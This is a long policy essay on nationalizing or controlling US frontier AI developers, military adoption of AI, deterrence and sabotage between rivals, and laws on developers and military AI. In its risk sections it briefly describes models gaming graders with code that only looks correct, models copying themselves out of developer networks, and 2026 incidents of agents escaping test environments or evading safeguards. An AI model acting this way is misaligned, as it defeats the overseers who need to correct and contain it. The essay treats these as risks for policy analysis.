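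Hegseth could have demanded that Anthropic supply Claude without the contract's limits or that it retrain the model. If he wanted the limits removed, the government could argue that the product was the same and only the terms had changed. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone, and a federal regulation normally lets companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favors the government on this point. A retrained Claude would be much more like a new product, and the company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how its models behave.

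The administration apparently dropped the threat within days, according to Lawfare, and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, so no court has decided either point. The distinction would matter a lot in a race to build better models, because a government can probably force a company to hand over an existing model but can't easily order researchers to invent the next one.

Congress also has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. It let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and then extended it only to September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would add five years.

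### Half the stock, or all of it

Sanders set out his plan in an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Large AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI*. A public fund would hold and vote the shares and have seats on the companies' boards. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so half of that company alone would be worth more than $480 billion. Fortune (2026) considers the plan unlikely to become law.

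With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block a company's decisions, such as releasing a dangerous model, but it couldn't force through its own, such as making the company build what the Pentagon wants.

Public ownership has some support outside the left. According to LPE Project, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders he agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not 50%, and Trump said he liked the idea. Gizmodo points out that the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In October, Trump announced that taxpayers would get 40% of the defense company Anduril's new submarine yard. Herbst could find no terms for that stake, so it may not give the government any say in running the yard.

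The best-known proposal for a joint project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give their orders top priority under the Defense Production Act. It did not ask for a government laboratory. Two years later no such program exists. The closest equivalent is an Energy Department AI platform, which FedScoop says would combine the department's computing resources with those of industry partners.

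Two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, proposed in May 2026 that governments nationalize parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replied that the state would do better as a referee. Ackerman goes much further than Baig and Annett in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which calls for the government to take the companies without paying their owners, using the Defense Production Act as "the lever of victory".

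The government can't use the Defense Production Act to seize a frontier developer, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. At its May valuation, Anthropic would cost nearly two thirds of the military budget the Pentagon has requested for next year, which Herbst's figures put at about $1.5 trillion.

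### Why a government might want control

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in something like a new Manhattan Project. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* attributes the prediction to his worry that China could steal critical research from poorly protected laboratories. In his earlier *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he called AGI the most powerful weapon people would ever create, but he wanted something like Operation Warp Speed, in which the government paid companies to develop coronavirus vaccines.

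The risk of theft is a weaker reason for state ownership of frontier developers than it seems. The US government owned the atomic bomb project, yet Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos still passed the design to the Soviet Union. A state has tools that companies lack, such as a counterintelligence service, but it can use them to protect private contractors too. To stop theft, it mainly needs the power to require developers to take security precautions.

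The argument that a government should command anything as dangerous as a weapon is harder to answer. When the administration asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their code-breaking research, the companies announced tighter security but no pause. No government would let a company that tested nuclear weapons decide for itself whether to pause. But most of what a frontier model does has nothing to do with weapons, so a state that took over a developer to control its code-breaking would also run a service that helps people write software and do their homework.

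In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argues from the left that a handful of executives should not control a technology that their own staff consider extremely dangerous. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Outsiders can't see inside the companies, so they can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to raise the share price.

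Ackerman also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators could block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller disasters legal. A developer drafting the rules for its own products is more troubling.

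His two suspicions about the companies lead to different policies. If they are building a weapon of mass destruction, the public has a strong reason to take it from them. If they are inflating a bubble, the public would be taking over a business that is about to lose most of its value, though under Ackerman's plan it would have paid nothing for the business.

Nationalization could also end the race between companies. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers. A single project that merged the American developers could delay a model for safety tests without losing customers to a domestic competitor. Two governments might also negotiate limits more easily than two governments and half a dozen companies. But the project would still be racing China, and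 a long delay would use up its lead.

### Talent, executive power and alarm abroad

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against nationalization in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a March 2026 column for The Free Press. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he accepts that top-down control produced the atomic bomb but argues that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China. He adds that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. Cowen expects a government takeover to destroy the companies behind American progress and give competitors the lead.

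A government project could afford the researchers' pay. Paying 500 researchers $20 million each would cost $10 billion a year, a little over 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. But federal pay scales stop far below $20 million, so a contractor would have to employ the researchers, and some would refuse to work for the government at any salary.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objects to partial ownership. His paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing. Thierer thinks industries discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who co-own AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical methods to support. He prefers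 broad taxes and general regulation. He wrote in June, when senior officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about government shareholdings or profit-sharing.

His argument is less convincing against a small stake that only pays dividends. Even then, the government would have a reason to favor companies it partly owned when awarding contracts.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, warns that America can't "out-nationalize a totalitarian state". This is partly wrong about China, because commercial developers build the best models there too. But that fact strengthens NetChoice's case against state ownership.

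In an extract from the column, Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes "the bad guy itself". He gives the Vietnam War as an example, and thinks the United States might behave worse if nobody could restrain it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates this fear. Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company. If the government had owned it, Hegseth could have ordered it to allow the surveillance, and the public might never have known. Ackerman hopes to use the Defense Production Act to put AI under public control, but Hegseth threatened to use the same law to remove a company's limits on surveillance. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Herbst.

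Congress could reduce the danger by setting rules for military AI, which Rozenshtein recommends regardless of who owns the developers. Without such rules, nationalization would move the decisions from a few executives to a few officials, who also command the police and the armed forces.

Other governments might see a state project as a bid for domination. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China to respond, possibly with sabotage. This is plausible, but China already faces American companies that supply the Pentagon and cut off foreign users when Washington orders them to. It might care more about a sudden jump in secrecy or spending than about who owned the developers.

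### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has so far relied mostly on pressure and voluntary agreements. In June 2026 it issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as a win for those who want AI to develop faster. The order lets officials designate "covered frontier models" and directs three agencies to set up classified tests. One of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. If the government struggles to staff its model tests, it would probably also struggle to manage a whole developer, unless it kept the company's managers.

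In late September, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with Trump. It contains no penalties or deadlines. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. He had just ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't mean that the force deals only with AI far beyond human ability.

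Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and their job is to deal with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

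The Force has no budget or legal authority, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can't buy chips or order a company to do anything, so it falls far short of the project Aschenbrenner predicted. But its members have considerable power in their other jobs, where they can investigate the companies the Force deals with or end their contracts. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and on October 14 it sent both companies formal demands for documents. Michael ran the Pentagon's move away from Claude.

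### Would a takeover slow research down?

The Manhattan Project shows that an army can run frontier research quickly. The US Army took charge of the work in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. It bought most things through slow procedures, but unusual conditions let it avoid them for this project.

The United States was at war and feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Within days of his appointment to lead the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves secured top priority for scarce materials and approved the purchase of a large site in Tennessee. The project spent about $2 billion, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Groves didn't have to write a requirement for a future budget or persuade a military service to give up something it liked. He also had a clear goal, and it would be obvious whether the bomb worked.

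The Army owned the project but left much of the work to others. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and its engineers insisted on room for more fuel than the physicists thought necessary. Hanford's first reactor needed that extra fuel when its chain reaction unexpectedly died out. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract. The Army had planned to put the scientists there in uniform, but dropped the idea after the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected. The Army was also flexible about nationality. Enrico Fermi designed the world's first reactor in 1942, and for most of that year he was still an Italian citizen and officially an enemy.

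Government ownership alone did not make a project fast. After the Second World War, the United States spent nearly 15 years and about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, and President Kennedy canceled it in 1961 with little to show for the money. The aircraft was probably a worse idea than the atomic bomb, because the shielding needed to protect its crew from the reactor was very heavy. But in wartime, officials would have had a strong reason to stop the project sooner and use the money elsewhere.

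A nationalized AI developer would depend on Congress for money to buy chips and pay salaries. If it started with as much compute as a private competitor whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and a late budget then froze its compute for six months, it would have 63% of the competitor's compute (1/√2.5). After a two-year freeze, the time the Pentagon normally needs to plan a budget, it would have 16%. The 2024 commission's plan for multiyear contracts, with top priority for orders, would remove much of this delay.

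Congress couldn't recreate the labor market of 1942 as easily. Physicists who wanted to work on a chain reaction had few alternatives to the Manhattan Project, and many of them had fled the Nazis. AI researchers can join a startup or move abroad. Many are foreign citizens, whom a project with ordinary security rules might shut out. The June order that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models covered the company's own employees. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, three times as long as America's lead over China.

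Groves also had no existing business to disrupt. Anthropic earns about 99% of its revenue outside government, so a project that worked only for the state would need taxpayers to replace that money. If the project kept Anthropic's customers, it would have to release products and compete on price, which government agencies rarely do well.

If nationalization put developers under an ordinary department, with yearly budgets, civil service pay and standard clearances, it would probably bring the military's bureaucratic friction into AI research. A project that companies ran under long contracts could avoid most of that friction, but it would be closer to a much larger version of today's contracts than to nationalization. Congress would be most willing to suspend its usual rules in a crisis, perhaps after a Chinese breakthrough, but that is also when a reorganization that delayed work by even a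 few months would do the most harm.

The Manhattan Project also avoided friction only until the bomb was ready. In 1947, the armed forces still lacked teams to assemble the weapons. A government that owned the world's best AI developer would likewise still have to connect the developer's models to military networks and teach officers to use them.

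## Whether slow military adoption makes the world safer

A weapon can't start a war before it reaches military units. If armed forces need ten years to field autonomous weapons, diplomats have time to agree on rules, engineers have time to find faults, and commanders in a crisis still have to talk to each other before anything irreversible happens. On this argument, the tests and reviews that frustrate the Pentagon are also an unintended safety measure.

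The extra time from slow military adoption helps only if somebody uses it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepts that bureaucracy, fear of risk and a strong preference for human control may slow the military use of AI. But he expects competition to make the delay intolerable, and in 2025 he saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare for crises that AI speeds up.

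The time is also worth little if the main danger lies in building the most capable systems. Keeping a model away from an infantry brigade doesn't make it safer in the data center where its developer trains it. The dangers arise in three places:

| Where the danger arises | Dangers | What has to happen first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Loss of control, theft, corner-cutting between rivals | A developer builds a capable enough model |
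| Fielding | Targeting errors, escalation at machine speed, AI in nuclear command | Armed forces use AI in operations |
| Between development and fielding | An attack on a rival's AI program | A government fears the lead its rival is about to gain |

### Dangers in development

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Brundage thinks it is getting easier to build systems that know what people want, but harder to make sure the systems care. Developers train models partly by trial and error, and a model can learn to write code that looks right to whoever grades it but doesn't work. A model might also copy itself out of its developer's network so that nobody could interfere with its goal.

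Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or comparable harm. AI with the wrong goals could take over, or a small group could use obedient AI to dominate the world. Fear of a rival's AI could start a war. Many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or competition could push people to gradually hand power to AI. None of the five requires military adoption of AI. They rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to consider the others. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

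Theft could put a dangerous model in the hands of someone less careful. Brundage worries that developers will build extremely capable systems before they can reliably keep out the most skilled state hackers.

He also found signs of corner-cutting. In 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Outside experts typically got a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods may explain part of the change.

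Governments can cut corners on safety too. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters said the country needed it to stay ahead of China, but it didn't become law. Abiri objects that giving up oversight yields only a short lead, because the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentages understate the gap, but even a lead of about half a year is too little to justify giving up oversight, unless AI starts to speed up AI research and the lead grows.

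Slower military purchasing would relieve little of this pressure, since developers compete mostly for civilian customers.

### Dangers in fielding

Armed forces can only misuse the AI they have. Officers who trust a targeting system too much may approve a mistake they would otherwise have caught, as some may have done before the Minab strike.

Fast systems could also turn a small clash into a war. Brundage calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when prices collapsed within minutes. One side's system detects a threat and responds, the other side's system reacts, and both do serious damage before any leader understands what is happening. A hotline between capitals might be too slow to stop it.

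Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, is less worried. He finds strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident, and thinks AI is unlikely to start one by itself, at least in the near term. But that evidence comes from wars in which people had time to decide, and Brundage worries that they will no longer have it. A flash war also requires both sides to react quickly, so a military that kept people in charge might stop the escalation, though it could lose ships or aircraft while its officers worked out what had happened.

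The worst place for such a chain reaction would be nuclear command. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Governments may still be tempted to automate retaliation, because an enemy could then no longer hope that a leader would lose their nerve. Mueller mentions this as perhaps the ultimate way to make a threat believable, and compares it to the "doomsday machine" that the strategist Herman Kahn imagined during the Cold War.

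### The incidents of 2026

Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside computer systems during tests or internal use. No armed force was involved. These incidents show that a model can do harm outside its developer's own systems before any customer has access to it. They are weaker evidence that a model would permanently escape human control.

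Military use has done far more visible harm, as at Minab, though it is unclear how much AI contributed there. Armies are the greater worry when judged by deaths so far, and developers when judged by the number of disclosed break-ins.

We can't tell from the two counts whether developers or armed forces pose the larger risk. Developers published their incidents, while armed forces keep most of theirs secret. Developers also test their models for bad behavior, so they find more of it. And nobody has published how many times a model ran without trouble, or how many AI-assisted strikes hit the right target, so we can't calculate a failure rate for either.

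Counts are least useful for rare disasters. Suppose AI development carried a 0.1% chance each year of killing 100 million people. The expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, but there would be a 99% chance of no such disaster in ten years. A decade without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the risk was zero rather than 0.1%.

### Attacking a rival's AI program

Even without advanced AI, a government can attack a data center with missiles or saboteurs if it is afraid enough of what the data center will produce.

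In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. A rival that kept control of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by secretly sabotaging a rival's training runs and go as far as destroying data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat alone might persuade countries to avoid provocative projects, and that this standoff may arise by default if sabotage is easy.

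Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar result with game theory. In his simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising because players who expect to meet again usually cooperate more easily. Cooperation becomes possible in his model when the countries also face shared dangers, such as AI that nobody controls.

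Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and guesses how likely each is, given the ones before:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China then sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down to avoid a world war (60%).

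Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it holds back American development. They also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China goes ahead with the sabotage and the United States doesn't back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that the strategy could come fairly close to causing a disaster, even though it is meant to prevent one.

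Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have a clear threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war. He adds that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because both sides could retaliate after an attack, whereas this standoff would depend on both being constantly ready to attack first.

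Delaney thinks computing power is still centralized enough to sabotage fairly easily. The two may have different goals in mind, because delaying one company's largest training run is far easier than stopping American AI research. In reply to the point about thresholds, he says that Russia doesn't know exactly when NATO would shoot down one of its jets, but the uncertainty still deters it.

### What an attacker would have to believe

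Horowitz told ChinaTalk that a Chinese attack to stop the United States from reaching AGI would rest on three assumptions:

- AGI is a finish line, and a country's capabilities jump when it crosses it.
- Coming second is worthless, because the winner's new capabilities immediately cancel out everything the others have.
- Progress is visible enough for the attacker to know what to hit and when.

He doubts all three. A government that was even slightly unsure might prefer to wait and try to catch up, since the alternative is war with a nuclear power. He expects more spying and perhaps some sabotage instead, and thinks people exaggerate how easy sabotage is. Stuxnet was very hard to carry out, and knocking out one data center wouldn't stop a country that has many.

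The third assumption looks especially weak, since even Anthropic may have been slow to notice its own acceleration. An intelligence explosion would make the first two more plausible, but it might make progress still harder for outsiders to follow.

An attacker could also act on false assumptions. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He therefore advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The US government can't do much to limit exaggeration alone, because AI companies have an interest in making large claims to investors.

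The attacker might also be the country in the lead. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI knows its own capabilities better than its rival does and may expect to win.

### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

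Mueller sorts the possible defenses into three groups. He calls the first "protect and preempt". A country can hide its data centers, strengthen them, spread them out and keep spare capacity, so that an attack looks unlikely to work. It pays for most of this in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever is still unprotected. The country could also destroy its rival's means of attack first, but that might start the war it wants to avoid.

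With "threaten and respond", a country promises to retaliate. This may be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for powerful armed forces. But the threat has to be believable, and the victim has to know who attacked. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may not deter a country that is losing the race, because it might accept a setback of its own to cause the leader a bigger one.

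"Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive. The leader could share technology, be more open about what it is doing, or leave its data centers vulnerable so that rivals could still punish it for abusing its lead. Leaving them vulnerable conflicts with protecting them. Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity as an option for people who want the threat of sabotage to work, but it would also make theft easier.

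Mueller prefers measures that serve one purpose without undermining the others, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this idea. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whichever course AI takes. It would not aim to win the race or to slow it. The model is the Cold War, when each superpower became less tempted to strike first once both had nuclear forces that could survive an attack.

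Companies and civilian agencies could do much of the work of protecting data centers. But the armed forces have to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and they can't do that if they take ten years to field the necessary tools. So a strategy meant to prevent war depends partly on faster military adoption.

### Uncertainty or speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that states assume the worst when they can't tell how far a rival has got or what it intends. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress could shorten the uncertain period before AGI. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival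 would react to sanctions or a blockade, so they would misread each other less often.

Brundage thinks fast AI progress is itself the danger. It leaves less time to test and secure models, and a state that believes its rival will soon be able to disable its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first. The superpowers had years to develop the ideas and diplomacy that stabilized the Cold War, but the balance in AI can change within weeks or months.

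In 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been closer to Brundage's forecast.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed. She assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results and the scale of each other's training. A race gives them reasons to hide this information, and Anthropic and OpenAI already keep some of their most sensitive results secret. If progress is fast and secret, governments face Brundage's danger without the clarity Kreps hopes for.

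### What slow adoption changes

Slow adoption most clearly reduces the dangers of fielding AI. Armed forces that use less AI will make fewer mistakes from trusting it and set off fewer automatic reactions. Keeping AI out of nuclear command is worth almost any loss of efficiency. The benefit is smaller for targeting, because people using outdated databases also bomb the wrong buildings, and a well-connected AI system might catch some of their errors.

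Slow military adoption does almost nothing to prevent loss of control, theft or corner-cutting in development. It also doesn't stop a small group from using a published model to design a disease.

The effect of slow military adoption on preventive attack depends on how long the leader's advantage in models lasts. If China is six months behind and American forces need two years to adopt a new capability, China will have a similar model 18 months before those forces are ready, so it can wait instead of attacking. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may in any case plan to let the Americans get to AGI first and then make better use of it themselves.

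Suppose a shortage of chips put China five years behind the United States in AI models, and American forces took two years to adopt new models. Those forces would be ready three years before China caught up, but Chinese leaders would have two years to attack before the United States turned its lead into weapons. Faster adoption would shorten that period, though it might also frighten them into acting sooner. Slow adoption is therefore most reassuring when the lead in models is short, and it could become dangerous if AI research accelerates and the leader pulls away.

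Armed forces that put off using AI may also end up rushing to adopt it in the first weeks of a war, when they have the least time to test it. Officers who get their first AI system during a crisis won't have months to learn which of its answers need checking.

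## Governing developers and compute, or governing military uses

A government that wants to reduce these dangers can regulate the companies that build frontier models and the chips they use, or what armed forces do with the finished systems. People who think laboratories decide the competition tend to want rules for the laboratories, while those who think military adoption decides it would want rules for the armed forces. But rules also have to be enforceable, and chips are much easier to control than software.

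### Counting chips

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit connection can copy it in under 14 minutes. Afterwards nobody can tell how many copies exist. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips is a physical machine that can't be copied, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to ten kilowatts. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so a government can withhold them, as the United States tries to do with export controls. Large data centers also need buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that outsiders can see.

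Lawmakers already use compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. November's American export rule takes effect at 760 H100s, which would need about ten years to reach California's threshold. A site with 81,000 H100s, the equivalent of Huawei's data center at Horinger, would need about five weeks.

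Counting chips doesn't show how they are used. The same data center can train a frontier model, recommend videos or pick military targets. A developer can also stay under a training-compute threshold by distilling someone else's model, so these thresholds work better for finding the leading developers than for finding everyone with a dangerous model.

### Laws on frontier developers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

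The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It still covers a model that a company sells to both the public and an army, but not the army's own system built on that model. The Act also leaves out research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is a large gap because Anthropic and OpenAI found their code-breaking methods with unreleased models.

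California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer doesn't have to assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model.

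New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A fine of that size is unlikely to change what a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars builds. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained when the governor signed it in July.

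These two laws can't do much about military use either, because the US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations. All three states can still require a developer to be open about a model that the Pentagon buys.

Most of these rules require companies to disclose risks but let them take those risks. The Commission can restrict sales, but a developer can still use a model in its own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the US government should be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release.

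### Rules on military AI

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favor of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open.

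The convention's 128 members will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States. The 98 states could write their own treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

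The Pentagon issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The 2023 version requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber tools and systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover Maven, which recommends targets to people who then order the strikes. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

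For AI in general, the Pentagon relies on principles and practices it calls Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the people in charge of Responsible AI were struggling. By February the department had reported 378 uses of AI, but the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That is one person for every 126 uses, although the military services are supposed to do much of the work themselves.

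The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes that officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems in those months that the council could have helped with, and that the council still has no charter. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

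More staff may not be enough, because the department has also changed what Responsible AI means. The program began as a way to make AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO, Hegseth's January strategy expanded it to include using models whose suppliers place no limits on lawful military uses. Anthropic refused a demand to remove such limits.

Kane and Chaudhry describe the same mismatch between speed and oversight. In May the Pentagon went from one frontier AI supplier on its most secret networks to eight, without a similar increase in the people and equipment that test their models. Trump's June memorandum made assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to it.

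Kane and Chaudhry, like the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, treat testing as a way to speed up adoption, because people avoid tools they don't trust. This argument is persuasive for a tool that staff are free to ignore, but less persuasive for a targeting system that officers already trust too much, where better testing might rightly slow them down.

### The October Senate bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to use the Pentagon's contracts to regulate AI developers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies that have AI contracts worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights (the numbers that make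 up a trained model) and whether the models have evaded safeguards or taken actions nobody asked for. They would have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behavior within seven days. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still correct.

This is the most direct attempt so far to connect rules for developers with rules for military AI, but it has two weaknesses. It wouldn't cover a developer that doesn't sell to the Pentagon, even one with the best model in the country. And in Vincent's account, the companies report to the Pentagon about themselves, but the Pentagon doesn't have to tell anyone how its officers use the models or what goes wrong.

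### Inspections that reveal too much

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, doubt that a treaty could limit military AI even if governments wanted one. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that inspections work when a technology's military form is easy to tell apart from its civilian form, as with a warship and a ferry, or when the technology belongs to a narrow industry, so that inspectors can look closely without learning much else. An inspector in a nuclear power plant, for example, learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

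Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI. The software that routes delivery drones can also route attack drones, and a government could switch it from one use to the other within hours. To check that a model wasn't for military use, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it, which would expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to catch cheating reveal more than governments can accept.

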